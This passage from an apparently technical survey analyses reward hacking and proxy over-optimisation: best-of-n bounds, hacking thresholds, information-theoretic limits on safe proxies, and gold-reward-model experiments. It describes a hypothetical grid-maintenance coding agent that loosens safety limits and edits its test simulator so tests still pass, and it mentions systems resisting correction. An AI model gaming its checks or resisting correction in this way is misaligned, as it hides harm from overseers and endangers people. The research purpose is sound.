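The first term covers the risk that the n samples contain nothing as good as the comparator's choice. One could imitate the comparator by accepting each sample with probability proportional to its density ratio under π*, capped at M. By Markov's inequality, at most C/M of the comparator's choices have a ratio above M. About M · log(R/ε) samples are almost always enough for one acceptance, so with n samples, M can be about n / log(R/ε). The imitation then fails at most about C · log(R/ε) / n of the time, and each failure loses at most R.

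The second term is the error that selection picks up. The average squared density ratio of best-of-n under π₀ is n²/(2n − 1), which is at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average |X| of the selected response is therefore at most √n · ε. This is the bound in the second-moment row of the quantiliser table, with n in place of 1/q.

Write A for R · C · log(R/ε). The sum A/n + ε√n is smallest when its derivative, −A/n² + ε/(2√n), is zero, so the best n is

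n = (2A/ε)^(2/3),

and the bound is then about 1.9 · (A · ε²)^(1/3). The table takes R = 1, C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and sets the unknown constants to 1.

| n | Risk of missing good responses | Selected error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

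The bound is lowest near n = 600 and fairly flat around it, so choosing an n that is off by a factor of two raises the bound by at most about 0.05. At n = 10,000 the bound is useless because V can't vary by more than 1. Ignoring the logarithm, the best n grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so reducing the proxy's error to an eighth makes the best n four times as large.

Because its constants are unknown, the formula gives only the approximate scale of the best n. The best n also differs between prompts, so a single value will be too large for some and too small for others. For example, if two prompts have the same error but coverages of 2 and 200, the best n for the second is about 22 times as large.

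### What best-of-n can't achieve

The growth in selected error is real, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose ordinary responses all have U = V = 0.5, but one response in n has a slightly higher U and a V lower by ε√n. The mean squared error is ε². Best-of-n draws at least one of these overrated responses about 63% of the time, and then always returns one. With ε = 0.01 and n = 600, the average V drops from 0.5 to about 0.35. Even π₀, which has coverage 1, does better than best-of-n here. Huang and colleagues prove that for every n there are cases with low coverage where the shortfall is at least √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

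For every n, there is also provably a case with low coverage in which best-of-n has a shortfall of at least about ε^(2/3). When coverage is low, the lower limit on the shortfall for all methods is only about ε. With ε = 0.001, these values are about 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n does worse by this factor because n must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid rare responses with large errors.

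The loss disappears if coverage is measured more strictly, by the comparator's largest density ratio, C_∞. The first term then becomes R · exp(−n/C_∞), which shrinks much faster as n grows, and the best n is about C_∞ · log(R/ε). In the maths example, every correct answer has the same density ratio, so C_∞ is also 16. The best n is then about 74, and the bound falls from 0.37 to about 0.10.

However, C_∞ is often far larger than C. If the comparator tilts π₀ by a standard normal quantity with β = 1, its coverage is only 2.7, but its density ratio has no upper limit.

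### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses one setting for the number of samples and another for caution. It aims to sample from the policy with density ratio

w(y) = max(U(y) − t, 0) / β,

where t makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the average U minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from π₀, and it has the same form as the optimal policy under a Rényi limit of order 2.

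The algorithm first draws n responses and finds the t for which w averages 1 over them. It then draws a second batch, accepts each response with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R − t)/β, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw.

For example, suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, t is 0.5 and the density ratios are 0, 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, t is −0.5 and the ratios are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so the policy stays close to π₀.

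Once n is large enough, the shortfall from the comparator is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes each of the three terms equal to √C · ε, so their sum is within a constant factor of the limit for all methods. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.12, compared with 0.37 for best-of-n at its best n. The algorithm needs about 4,200 samples to reach 0.12 if the constants are again 1. Best-of-n with that many samples has a bound of 0.67.

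Drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. If V started above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as n grows, but not below that level. A KL penalty would work less well because, for some problems, no β gives the KL-penalised policy this guarantee, and simulating that policy by rejection sampling can take exp(R/β) draws.

The designer still needs C and ε to choose β. If the true ε is 0.01 but the designer believes it is 0.001, the last term of the bound rises from 0.04 to 0.4.

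### Penalising doubtful responses

This algorithm restrains every large increase in probability, whether or not the proxy is wrong about the response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and penalise individual responses instead. They return the candidate with the highest

U(y) − λ · α(y),

where α(y) estimates how uncertain the proxy is about y, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To obtain α, they train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network should predict these features badly for unfamiliar responses, and α is its squared error.

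The analysis of the rule uses a simple model where each response is a list of features with a joint normal distribution. U and V are both linear in the features and agree on a small subspace. V depends only on the part of the response within that subspace, so all the error comes from the part outside it.

If the proxy U and the true objective V are jointly normal with correlation r, best-of-n sampling on U raises V by r · M standard deviations, where M is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, roughly √(2 log n). Selecting on V directly would raise it by M standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the gains are 1.6 standard deviations from selecting on U and 3.2 from selecting on V.

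Yu and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions, the penalised rule beats best-of-n by at least a constant times √(log n). As n grows, the gap between its choice and the best candidate also becomes a negligible fraction of the best candidate's expected value. If V and X are independent and 1% of candidates have almost no error, selecting only among these reduces the pool from n to 0.01n, which hardly changes √(2 log n) when n is very large. But convergence is slow. By this approximation, the rule reaches 82% of the best value with a million samples and 91% with a trillion.

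Best-of-n already raises V here whenever r is positive, so the penalty leads to better responses but usually has no decline to prevent. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why V falls in practice. It also requires α to be large where the proxy is wrong, but a network trained on ordinary responses would not detect an error that is common among them, such as a preference for long answers.

### A bound on the error at every response

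A stronger assumption is that |X| is at most ζ for every possible response. Choosing the highest-scoring response then loses at most 2ζ of V, so the designer doesn't need to stop early.

With a KL penalty, the loss can be smaller still. Here a policy's score is its average V minus β times its KL divergence from π₀. The loss from tilting π₀ by U instead of V is then β times the KL divergence of the U-tilted policy from the V-tilted one. This loss is at most ζ²/(2β), which is 0.0005 for ζ = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

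Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a similar result for a system that learns its proxy while acting. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a response, observes V with some random noise and refits its proxy. It can choose only among N reward functions, and ζ is the largest error of the best one. With high probability, the total shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy is at most a constant times

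(1/β) · (d · log(NT) + T · ζ²).

Here d measures how many different observations are needed to determine the reward functions' predictions. When the bound is divided by T, its first part becomes small as the rounds accumulate if d grows slowly, but its second part still allows a loss of order ζ²/β per round. In tasks with H successive steps, the second part grows to H³ · ζ²/β per episode, so it is 1,000 times larger for ten steps than for one.

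The learner receives a true judgement in every round, which is far more information than a fixed proxy provides. The main results also assume that ζ is known, though Hong and colleagues suggest trying a range of values when it isn't. They leave heavy-tailed errors to future work. A sample of judgements alone cannot establish ζ, because a response outside the sample could have an error of any size.

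### The hacking threshold

A designer can measure where V peaks instead of calculating the best n from assumptions. Over-optimisation begins at this peak, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

They replace each score by its percentile u under π₀, written as a number between 0 and 1. This loses nothing for best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking. Let v(u) be the average V of responses at percentile u. The average V under best-of-n is then

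∫₀¹ v(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Suppose that v(u) = u up to the 95th percentile and then falls in a straight line to zero. The average V is 0.475 for a single draw, peaks at 0.72 when n = 6, and drops to 0.58 at n = 20 and 0.19 at n = 100. The hacking threshold is therefore only 6, even though the proxy ranks the bottom 95% of responses perfectly.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that for any bounded V, the average V changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too general. If v(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1, the average V is

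n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 1,000).

That gives V = 0.41 at n = 1, 0.52 at n = 3, 0.17 at n = 100 and 0.91 at n = 10,000, so V rises, falls and then rises again. The proof relies on a function that changes sign only once, but that function changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if v(u) changes direction at most once. Integration by parts gives the slope of the average V with respect to n as

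∫₀¹ v′(u) · |log u| · uⁿ du.

Suppose v rises up to percentile a and then falls. Dividing the slope by aⁿ doesn't change its sign, and it weights the contribution from each percentile u by (u/a)ⁿ. As n grows, this factor shrinks the positive contributions from below a and enlarges the negative ones from above, so once the slope is negative, it stays negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a v that falls and then rises.

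Under this condition, only four curves are possible. The names are those of Khalaf and colleagues.

| Curve | V from n = 1 to n = 2 | V for very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

When n is very large, whether more samples raise or lower the average V depends on whether v rises or falls at the top percentile. Going from one sample to two changes the average V by exactly twice the covariance between V and u, so best-of-n sampling has a condition similar to the covariance condition for tilting.

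Khalaf and colleagues instead use the slope of v at the bottom percentile to predict whether the average V first rises or falls as n increases. This prediction can be wrong. Suppose v rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest 5% of responses and falls steadily back to 0 over the rest. Their rule predicts an initial rise, but best-of-2 lowers the average V from 0.50 to 0.35.

### Calibrating the threshold

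Their calibration method, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both U and V, converts the values of U to percentiles, and searches for the n at which

∫₀¹ v(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Best-of-n sampling should stop at the n where the average true objective, V, stops changing. This point is a peak only if V rises before it and falls after it, so the designer should also check V on both sides.

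Since n must be a whole number, best-of-n offers only coarse control when the threshold is low. Two variants allow finer adjustment:

- **Soft best-of-n** draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λU). At λ = 0 it reproduces π₀, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.
- **Best-of-Poisson**, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds 1 to get n. It then applies best-of-n.

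The percentile u of the response that best-of-Poisson selects has density (1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1)). The exponential factor has the same form as exponential tilting by u with β = 1/μ, and the other factor varies slowly. When the two methods reach the same average percentile, their KL divergences differ by at most about 0.007 nats. Exact tilting requires a sum over every possible response, whereas best-of-Poisson needs only samples. Because best-of-Poisson uses only the ranking of responses, it also caps the density ratio at 1 + μ, even if the raw score has a heavy tail.

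HedgeTune needs the true values of responses, but not access to the model's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these values from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge. In their main experiment, a reward model stood in for the true objective and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in total, which is more than human judges could supply. If the designer has only preference data, Khalaf and colleagues recommend an ordinary search over settings.

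Judging random samples from π₀ is an inefficient way to estimate the average V under best-of-n, because best-of-n mostly selects from the highest-scoring 1/n or so of samples. For this estimate, m judged samples from π₀ are about as informative as 2m/n judged best-of-n outputs. With n = 100, 1,000 judged samples are about as informative as 20 judged best-of-n outputs.

It is usually better to run best-of-n and judge the winners. The designer needs about 393 judged winners for each of two values of n to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in V between them, with a 5% two-sided test and 80% power.

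### The cost in true judgements

The number of judgements depends on whether the designer wants to establish a general tendency or rule out rare failures. To detect a correlation r between U and V with the same 5% test and 80% power, the standard approximation gives

((1.960 + 0.842) / atanh r)² + 3

judgements, or about 194 for r = 0.2. To rule out a failure of frequency δ at 95% confidence, the designer needs m samples without a failure, where (1 − δ)ᵐ = 0.05. This makes m about 3/δ, as in the example of the trading plans.

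| Goal | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of 0.5 | 29 |
| Detect a correlation of 0.2 | 194 |
| Detect a correlation of 0.1 | 783 |
| Rule out failures in 1% of responses | 300 |
| Rule out failures in 0.1% of responses | 3,000 |
| Rule out failures in 0.01% of responses | 30,000 |

A few hundred judgements can therefore show that a proxy is useful for ordinary responses but miss the failures that best-of-n would select at large n. Suppose that one response in 1,000 has an error of 0.5 and a score above all others, while the rest have errors of only 0.001. A sample of 194 responses will include no bad ones 82% of the time. The designer will then estimate ε at 0.001, and the formula for the best n, with R = 1, C = 16 and constants of 1, will give about 3,700. The true ε is 0.016, and the formula would then give about 410. At n = 3,700, best-of-n returns a bad response more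 than 97% of the time.

Here, a rare large error accounts for nearly all of the mean squared error, but, as with estimates of the correlation, it doesn't affect the estimate until it appears in the sample. Until then, the spread of the observed errors doesn't reflect it either, so a confidence interval computed from them can be narrow and wrong.

Judging winners also takes fewer human judgements here than judging random samples. If a failure always ranks at the top, best-of-100 returns it about 100 times as often as π₀ does. To keep such failures below 1% of best-of-100 outputs, the designer must establish that they make up less than about 0.01% of π₀'s responses, which takes 30,000 judgements of random samples. Judging 300 winners is enough if none is a failure. The model must still generate 30,000 responses and the proxy must score them, but people assess only 300.

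The winners must come from the same prompts, base model, proxy and n as those in use. A good result at n = 100 is weak evidence of a good result at n = 10,000, where best-of-n regularly finds responses 100 times rarer.

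## How many bits a safe proxy needs

A designer who judges the winners of best-of-n can stop increasing n when the winners get worse. Suppose instead that the designer must fix the proxy U once, and that a very capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises U without further advice. The agent can learn about the true objective V only through U. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, such a proxy can be safe only if it carries a very large number of bits about V.

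The mutual information I(V; U) measures how many bits the proxy U carries about the true objective V. It is the average amount by which seeing U reduces uncertainty about V. If the designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds U from it, k must be at least I(V; U). For a reward model trained on human choices, the message is the record of those choices.

The result applies to any U that scores only outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call a consequentialist objective. It does not cover imitation, because a reward for acting as people do scores the actions themselves.

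### Two baselines

The contemporary value is the highest average V that a designer can achieve by picking a policy with no knowledge of the environment or V. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and does no further harm, so they treat the contemporary value as the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.

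The primordial value is the average V when an agent that fully understands the environment maximises a reward function containing no information about V. If several such functions give different averages, the highest is used. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

V lies between −1 and 1. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V under the same agent. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average V is below a threshold s, which can be anywhere between b and the contemporary value. If s is at the top of this range, performance even slightly worse than the status quo counts as catastrophic.

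To illustrate a disaster, Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes make a large blackout much more likely. A designer who thought of this trick could penalise it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

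### The lower bound

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that the agent might face. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's average V is at least s, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/a) · [ s · log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) · log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability b.

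The theorem assumes that the values of V for different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that V is independent of what the environment makes attainable. It also assumes that the designer puts no information about the environment into U, and that the agent maximises average U with full knowledge of the environment.

### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a special case. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe (V = 1) and the rest are unsafe (V = 0), but that 90% of policies lead to a safe outcome. Only one in a million outcomes can be attained, and the designer does not know which outcomes these are. An agent that picks a policy at random is then safe 90% of the time, while an agent that picks an arbitrary attainable outcome and steers towards it is safe 1% of the time.

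A thought experiment helps show how much information U must contain. Each outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000,000. One label is then drawn, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. The agent brings about the attainable outcome with the highest U. Because the designer fixes U before the draw, the highest-U outcome with each label must be good.

Without any information about V, the top choice under a given label is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

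0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits.

The outcomes under one label give no information about those under another, so the bits needed for each label add up to a total of 2.33 million. A designer who secured a safe choice under half of the labels and ignored the rest would need more bits, about 3.3 million, for almost the same average safety.

The bound is fairly tight in this case. The designer could give the highest scores to a list of 683,000 outcomes known to be safe. There is a 49.5% chance that at least one of them is attainable. If none is, there is still a small chance that the outcome is safe by luck, which brings the total chance of a safe outcome to 50%. With an efficient code, each entry takes about 6.6 bits, so about 4.5 million bits are enough.

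In this example, b is 0.01, the average of V, because V is never negative. The general theorem adds half the standard deviation to allow for negative values, which would raise b to about 0.06 and lower the bound to 1.1 million bits. But a tighter version in the proof gives 2.3 million.

### Is the number prohibitive?

The table shows how the bound depends on its three inputs.

| Threshold s | Baseline b | Attainability a | Bits needed, at least |
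|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 210,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Dividing b by 100 multiplies the bound by only 2.4, whereas dividing a by 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on attainability, which no one has measured for a real system.

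A designer could feasibly supply 2.3 million bits, which is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the designer would need at least 400,000 words, the length of a few long novels. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices, or about 12 million if people chose wrongly at random a quarter of the time. Collecting that many would be expensive, but a large company could pay for it. The last row would require billions of choices, more than anyone could collect from people.

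Marklund and colleagues give a much larger estimate for the coding agent. An outcome in this case is the whole future sequence of prompts, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. The designer would need to specify millions or billions of sequences, since any particular one is very unlikely to be attainable.

However, the expression in brackets is the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe that outcome in full. It reaches a terabyte only if the share of safe outcomes is about one in 2 to the power of several trillion. The share may be that small if almost all conceivable sequences are random noise. But a designer could then exclude most unsafe outcomes with one short rule against noise, and the assumption of independence does not allow for such rules.

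### If the true objective follows a pattern

Independence means that what the designer conveys about one outcome doesn't help with the next. (The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards makes a similar assumption, that the true reward can be anything that fits the observations.) In practice, people generalise all the time, so someone who learns that a blackout in one town is bad does not need to ask about the next town.

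U cannot carry more bits about V than it takes to specify V completely. If V were a weighted sum of 100 known features, and 20 bits were enough for each weight, 2,000 bits would determine V for every outcome, attainable or not. Human values are surely more complicated, but the theorem gives no estimate of how complicated they are. The large number follows from its assumption that human values have no pattern.

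Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version of the result. They divide the outcomes into known groups, with V constant within each group and independent between groups. The bound stays the same, except that a becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that grouping would not help the coding agent, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in a group are always attainable or unattainable together, the group's attainability equals that of a single outcome.

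This assumption about similar outcomes greatly affects the bound. Suppose that each group contains a million outcomes and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound is still 2.3 million bits if these chances are perfectly linked within a group, but it falls to 3.7 bits if they are independent, because the agent can then reach some member of any given group 63% of the time. Real cases presumably lie somewhere in between. One broad group might also be attainable almost everywhere, such as all the outcomes in which the agent switches itself off and people carry on as before. A proxy could favour that group using very few bits, but the agent would then be useless.

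### Asking later

The factor of a million in the example arises entirely because the designer sends the message before knowing which label is drawn. If the designer knew the label, 2.33 bits could be enough, because U would need a good choice under that label only.

The agent could also propose attainable outcomes one at a time and ask whether each is safe. With 1% of outcomes safe, it would have an even chance of finding a safe one within 69 questions. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as a way around their bound, but leave open when it would work. The method requires people to judge a proposal correctly before the agent acts on it, and the grid agent's edited simulator shows how an agent might mislead them.

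Ordinary training already departs partly from the assumption. When people compare the current model's outputs, they judge outcomes that this model can reach, so the designer wastes fewer bits on outcomes it cannot reach.

### A few bits and weak optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a converse, which they call Goldilocks' law. It covers exponential tilting of whole policies by their average U, with pressure λ = 1/β. The base distribution, P₀, is uniform over the best uninformed policies. For any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about V and a pressure λ > 0 at which the average V exceeds the contemporary value. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and the best uninformed policies must sometimes differ in V.

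In the proof, U is ηV plus independent normal noise. Choosing a small enough η makes the information as small as desired. At λ = 0, the slope of the average V is η times the average variance of V among the policies in P₀. This slope is positive for every η above zero, so the covariance condition for a helpful first step holds.

The gain can be tiny. Suppose the agent has two policies, each leading to a different outcome whose value V is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With η = 0.1 and noise of variance 1, U carries at most 0.014 bits about V. Even if the agent always picks the policy with the higher score, the average V rises only from 0 to 0.06.

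The theorem also shows only that V rises at first, so the designer can't use it to find the right λ. It doesn't apply to every proxy with K bits, either. The proxy −ηV + noise carries as much information about V as ηV + noise, but optimising it lowers V from the first step. The designer therefore can't establish that a proxy is safe from the number of bits alone, and must also know at least the sign of its covariance with V.

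### One wrong state

A proxy can contain almost all the information about V and still be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose training guarantees that U and V agree on most states of the world. The paper calls U catastrophic if optimising U without limit drives the average V to its lowest possible value, whatever the starting distribution and optimisation method.

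The finite model has N states. The proxy U and the true objective V both lie between 0 and 1, and they may differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If V is not constant and no state has V = 1, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is at least 1/N, which allows U to be wrong about one state. The proof sets U to 1 for the state with the lowest V, so that the worst state has the highest U.

Their example is a junction with two trains and two switches.

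| Switches | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

U is correct in three of the four states, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and a proxy that was wrong in only one in a million could still cause the same failure.

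Perfect states, those with V = 1, provide some protection. If there are m of them and V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must underrate all m and overrate the worst state, so the critical error rate is (m + 1)/N.

In a continuous model, no error rate is low enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. A state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and U and V are continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that U and V differ by more than α with probability less than β, for states drawn from a fixed probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every positive α and β. It follows V except for a spike at the worst state, which is so narrow that a sampled state falls within it with probability less than β.

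Mutual information does not reveal this failure, because the bad proxy in the finite model lacks only the true value of one state. Someone who knew how the error arose could correct it, and Marklund and colleagues' proof replaces U with the best estimate of V given U. An agent that maximises U itself makes no such correction and treats the spike as true value.

These spikes matter much less when optimisation pressure is limited. A quantiliser that uses the test distribution as its base distribution loses at most α + β/q of V to error. With α = 0.01, β = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.02. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers as a possible way forward.

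### Existing and being likely

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that the one in their continuous proof is not particularly natural. To say how likely training is to produce one, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies it might produce. They suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, but note that changing the programming language used to measure simplicity can make any given function likely or unlikely.

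Suppose that training wrongly gives one of the railway's states a score of 1, and that each state is equally likely to be the wrong one. The agent then crashes the trains one time in four, and its average V is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a correct proxy. With N states, the chance that the error falls on the worst one is 1/N. But the agent still ends up in whichever state is overrated, so its average V is only the average over all states, and a single random error is enough to cancel the benefit of optimisation.

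Some damaging errors are also easy to make. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can visit a terminal goal worth M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy's only error is to give a reward of M/20 at an instrumental goal, which is just a means to the terminal one. Staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 at every step, which is more than occasional visits to the terminal goal earn, so an agent that maximises the proxy never reaches the terminal goal. This error seems far more natural than a spike on the worst possible state, because designers often reward useful intermediate steps.

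### Ranking every policy correctly

A designer might want a proxy that is simpler than V but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If U and V are unhackable, raising the average U never lowers the average V.

Their example is a robot that cleans some of three rooms, where V is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose which rooms to clean without randomising. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, while V ranks them the other way round.

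Ignoring finer differences in value is also safe in some cases and unsafe in others. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer can safely count them equally. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, a proxy that counts them equally wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe simplifications fail once the robot can randomise which rooms it cleans. For example, if the proxy U counts only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both U and the true objective V. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores U = 0.9 and V = 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the second does much better on the true objective.

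Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies, U and V are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, and if two linear functions point in different directions, there is always some direction in which one rises and the other falls. The pair is therefore hackable whenever the angle θ between U and V is above zero.

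A designer who wants no possible conflict therefore needs to know how V ranks every policy, which is nearly everything about V. This standard is very strict because it counts a tiny loss the same as a disaster and includes pairs of policies that no training process would compare. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when hackable proxies are safe under limited optimisation, as the bounds based on an angle or a correlation do. Even under this definition, every finite set of policies has an unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither equivalent nor trivial.

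### Leaving out part of what matters

The worst cases so far allow the errors to fall anywhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more specific error, in which V depends on L attributes of the world and the proxy covers only J of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because the agent could otherwise reduce that attribute further and spend the freed resources on one the proxy covers.

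*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. The true objective is V = x + y and the proxy is U = x, where x and y are at least zero and 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. V is highest, at 6.64, when x = y = 3.32. Maximising U leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, so V = 4.25. This lowers V if the starting point is x = y = 3, where V = 6, but raises it slightly if the starting point is x = y = 2, where V = 4.

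Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition for unlimited harm. For any level of V, the states that are within the budget and have V at or above that level must form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the budget or push V below the level. V can then fall arbitrarily low if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if y could drop to −10, maximising x would give V = −5.7.

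Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It shows harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in the example the floor at y = 0 prevents this. It also excludes every V that has a lowest possible value, although proxies clearly can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. (V has such a limit in the models of Marklund and Cross.)

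He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy must then leave V below its starting value. The condition holds at x = y = 3 but not at x = y = 2. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. It implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, but not that the result is worse than the start.

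Actual Balance requires little knowledge of V. A university department that counts publications may be unable to measure the significance of its papers, but it can be confident that a large number of insignificant papers would be worse than its present output. It then knows that unlimited optimisation will do harm, but not when the harm will begin, because these results describe only where optimisation ends.

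Adding the missing attributes to the proxy does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute in V but trade them off differently than V does. Such a proxy can lead to any state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. A restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might therefore serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In Neth's example, U = x + 0.05y includes both attributes, but maximising it still gives y = 0.

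Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, while the other attributes stay fixed. Neth points out that the designer would have to be able to measure every attribute and how strongly V depends on it, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

He suggests optimising until things get worse, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. Each check requires only one bit of information, which is whether V has gone up or down. This method may never reach the best state, and V could fall from the first step. The designer must also notice the decline in time and still be able to stop the system.

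### A limit set in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't rely on finding the point where the true objective, V, starts to fall. No one can write V down as a formula, so no one can know the tail of the error distribution, which they think determines whether strong optimisation helps or harms. Since errors can grow in any respect that the proxy leaves unconstrained, they consider harm the plausible default. They also fear that a capable system would resist correction once V had started to fall. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

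Their premise is right for a designer who has only proxy scores, but too strong for one who can have outputs judged as optimisation pressure increases, for example by having the winners of best-of-n judged. Such checks may miss rare failures. When the error X depends on V, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the tail of the error also matters less than Maier and colleagues suggest.

They also note that training never fully achieves its stated objective, because data, model capacity and computing time are limited. This weakens the case for applying Marklund and colleagues' bound to current systems, since the bound assumes an agent that maximises U perfectly. Marklund and colleagues observe that developers usually stop training early and deploy models with fixed parameters, and that these models do not explicitly maximise an objective once deployed. But imperfect training adds its own errors,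 so it doesn't make the proxy any safer.

Maier and colleagues do not say how large the safety margin should be. A designer who knows nothing about V has no basis for choosing one.

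## Language-model experiments with a stand-in true objective

To find where the true objective V peaks, researchers have to score V for thousands of outputs at many levels of optimisation pressure. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold reward model.

1. The researchers use the gold model's scores to label which response in each pair is better.
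2. They train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels.
3. They optimise a policy against the proxy, usually by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
4. They score the policy's outputs with both models and plot the two scores against the KL divergence from π₀.

The gold score plays the part of V, the proxy score is U, and the gap between them is X.

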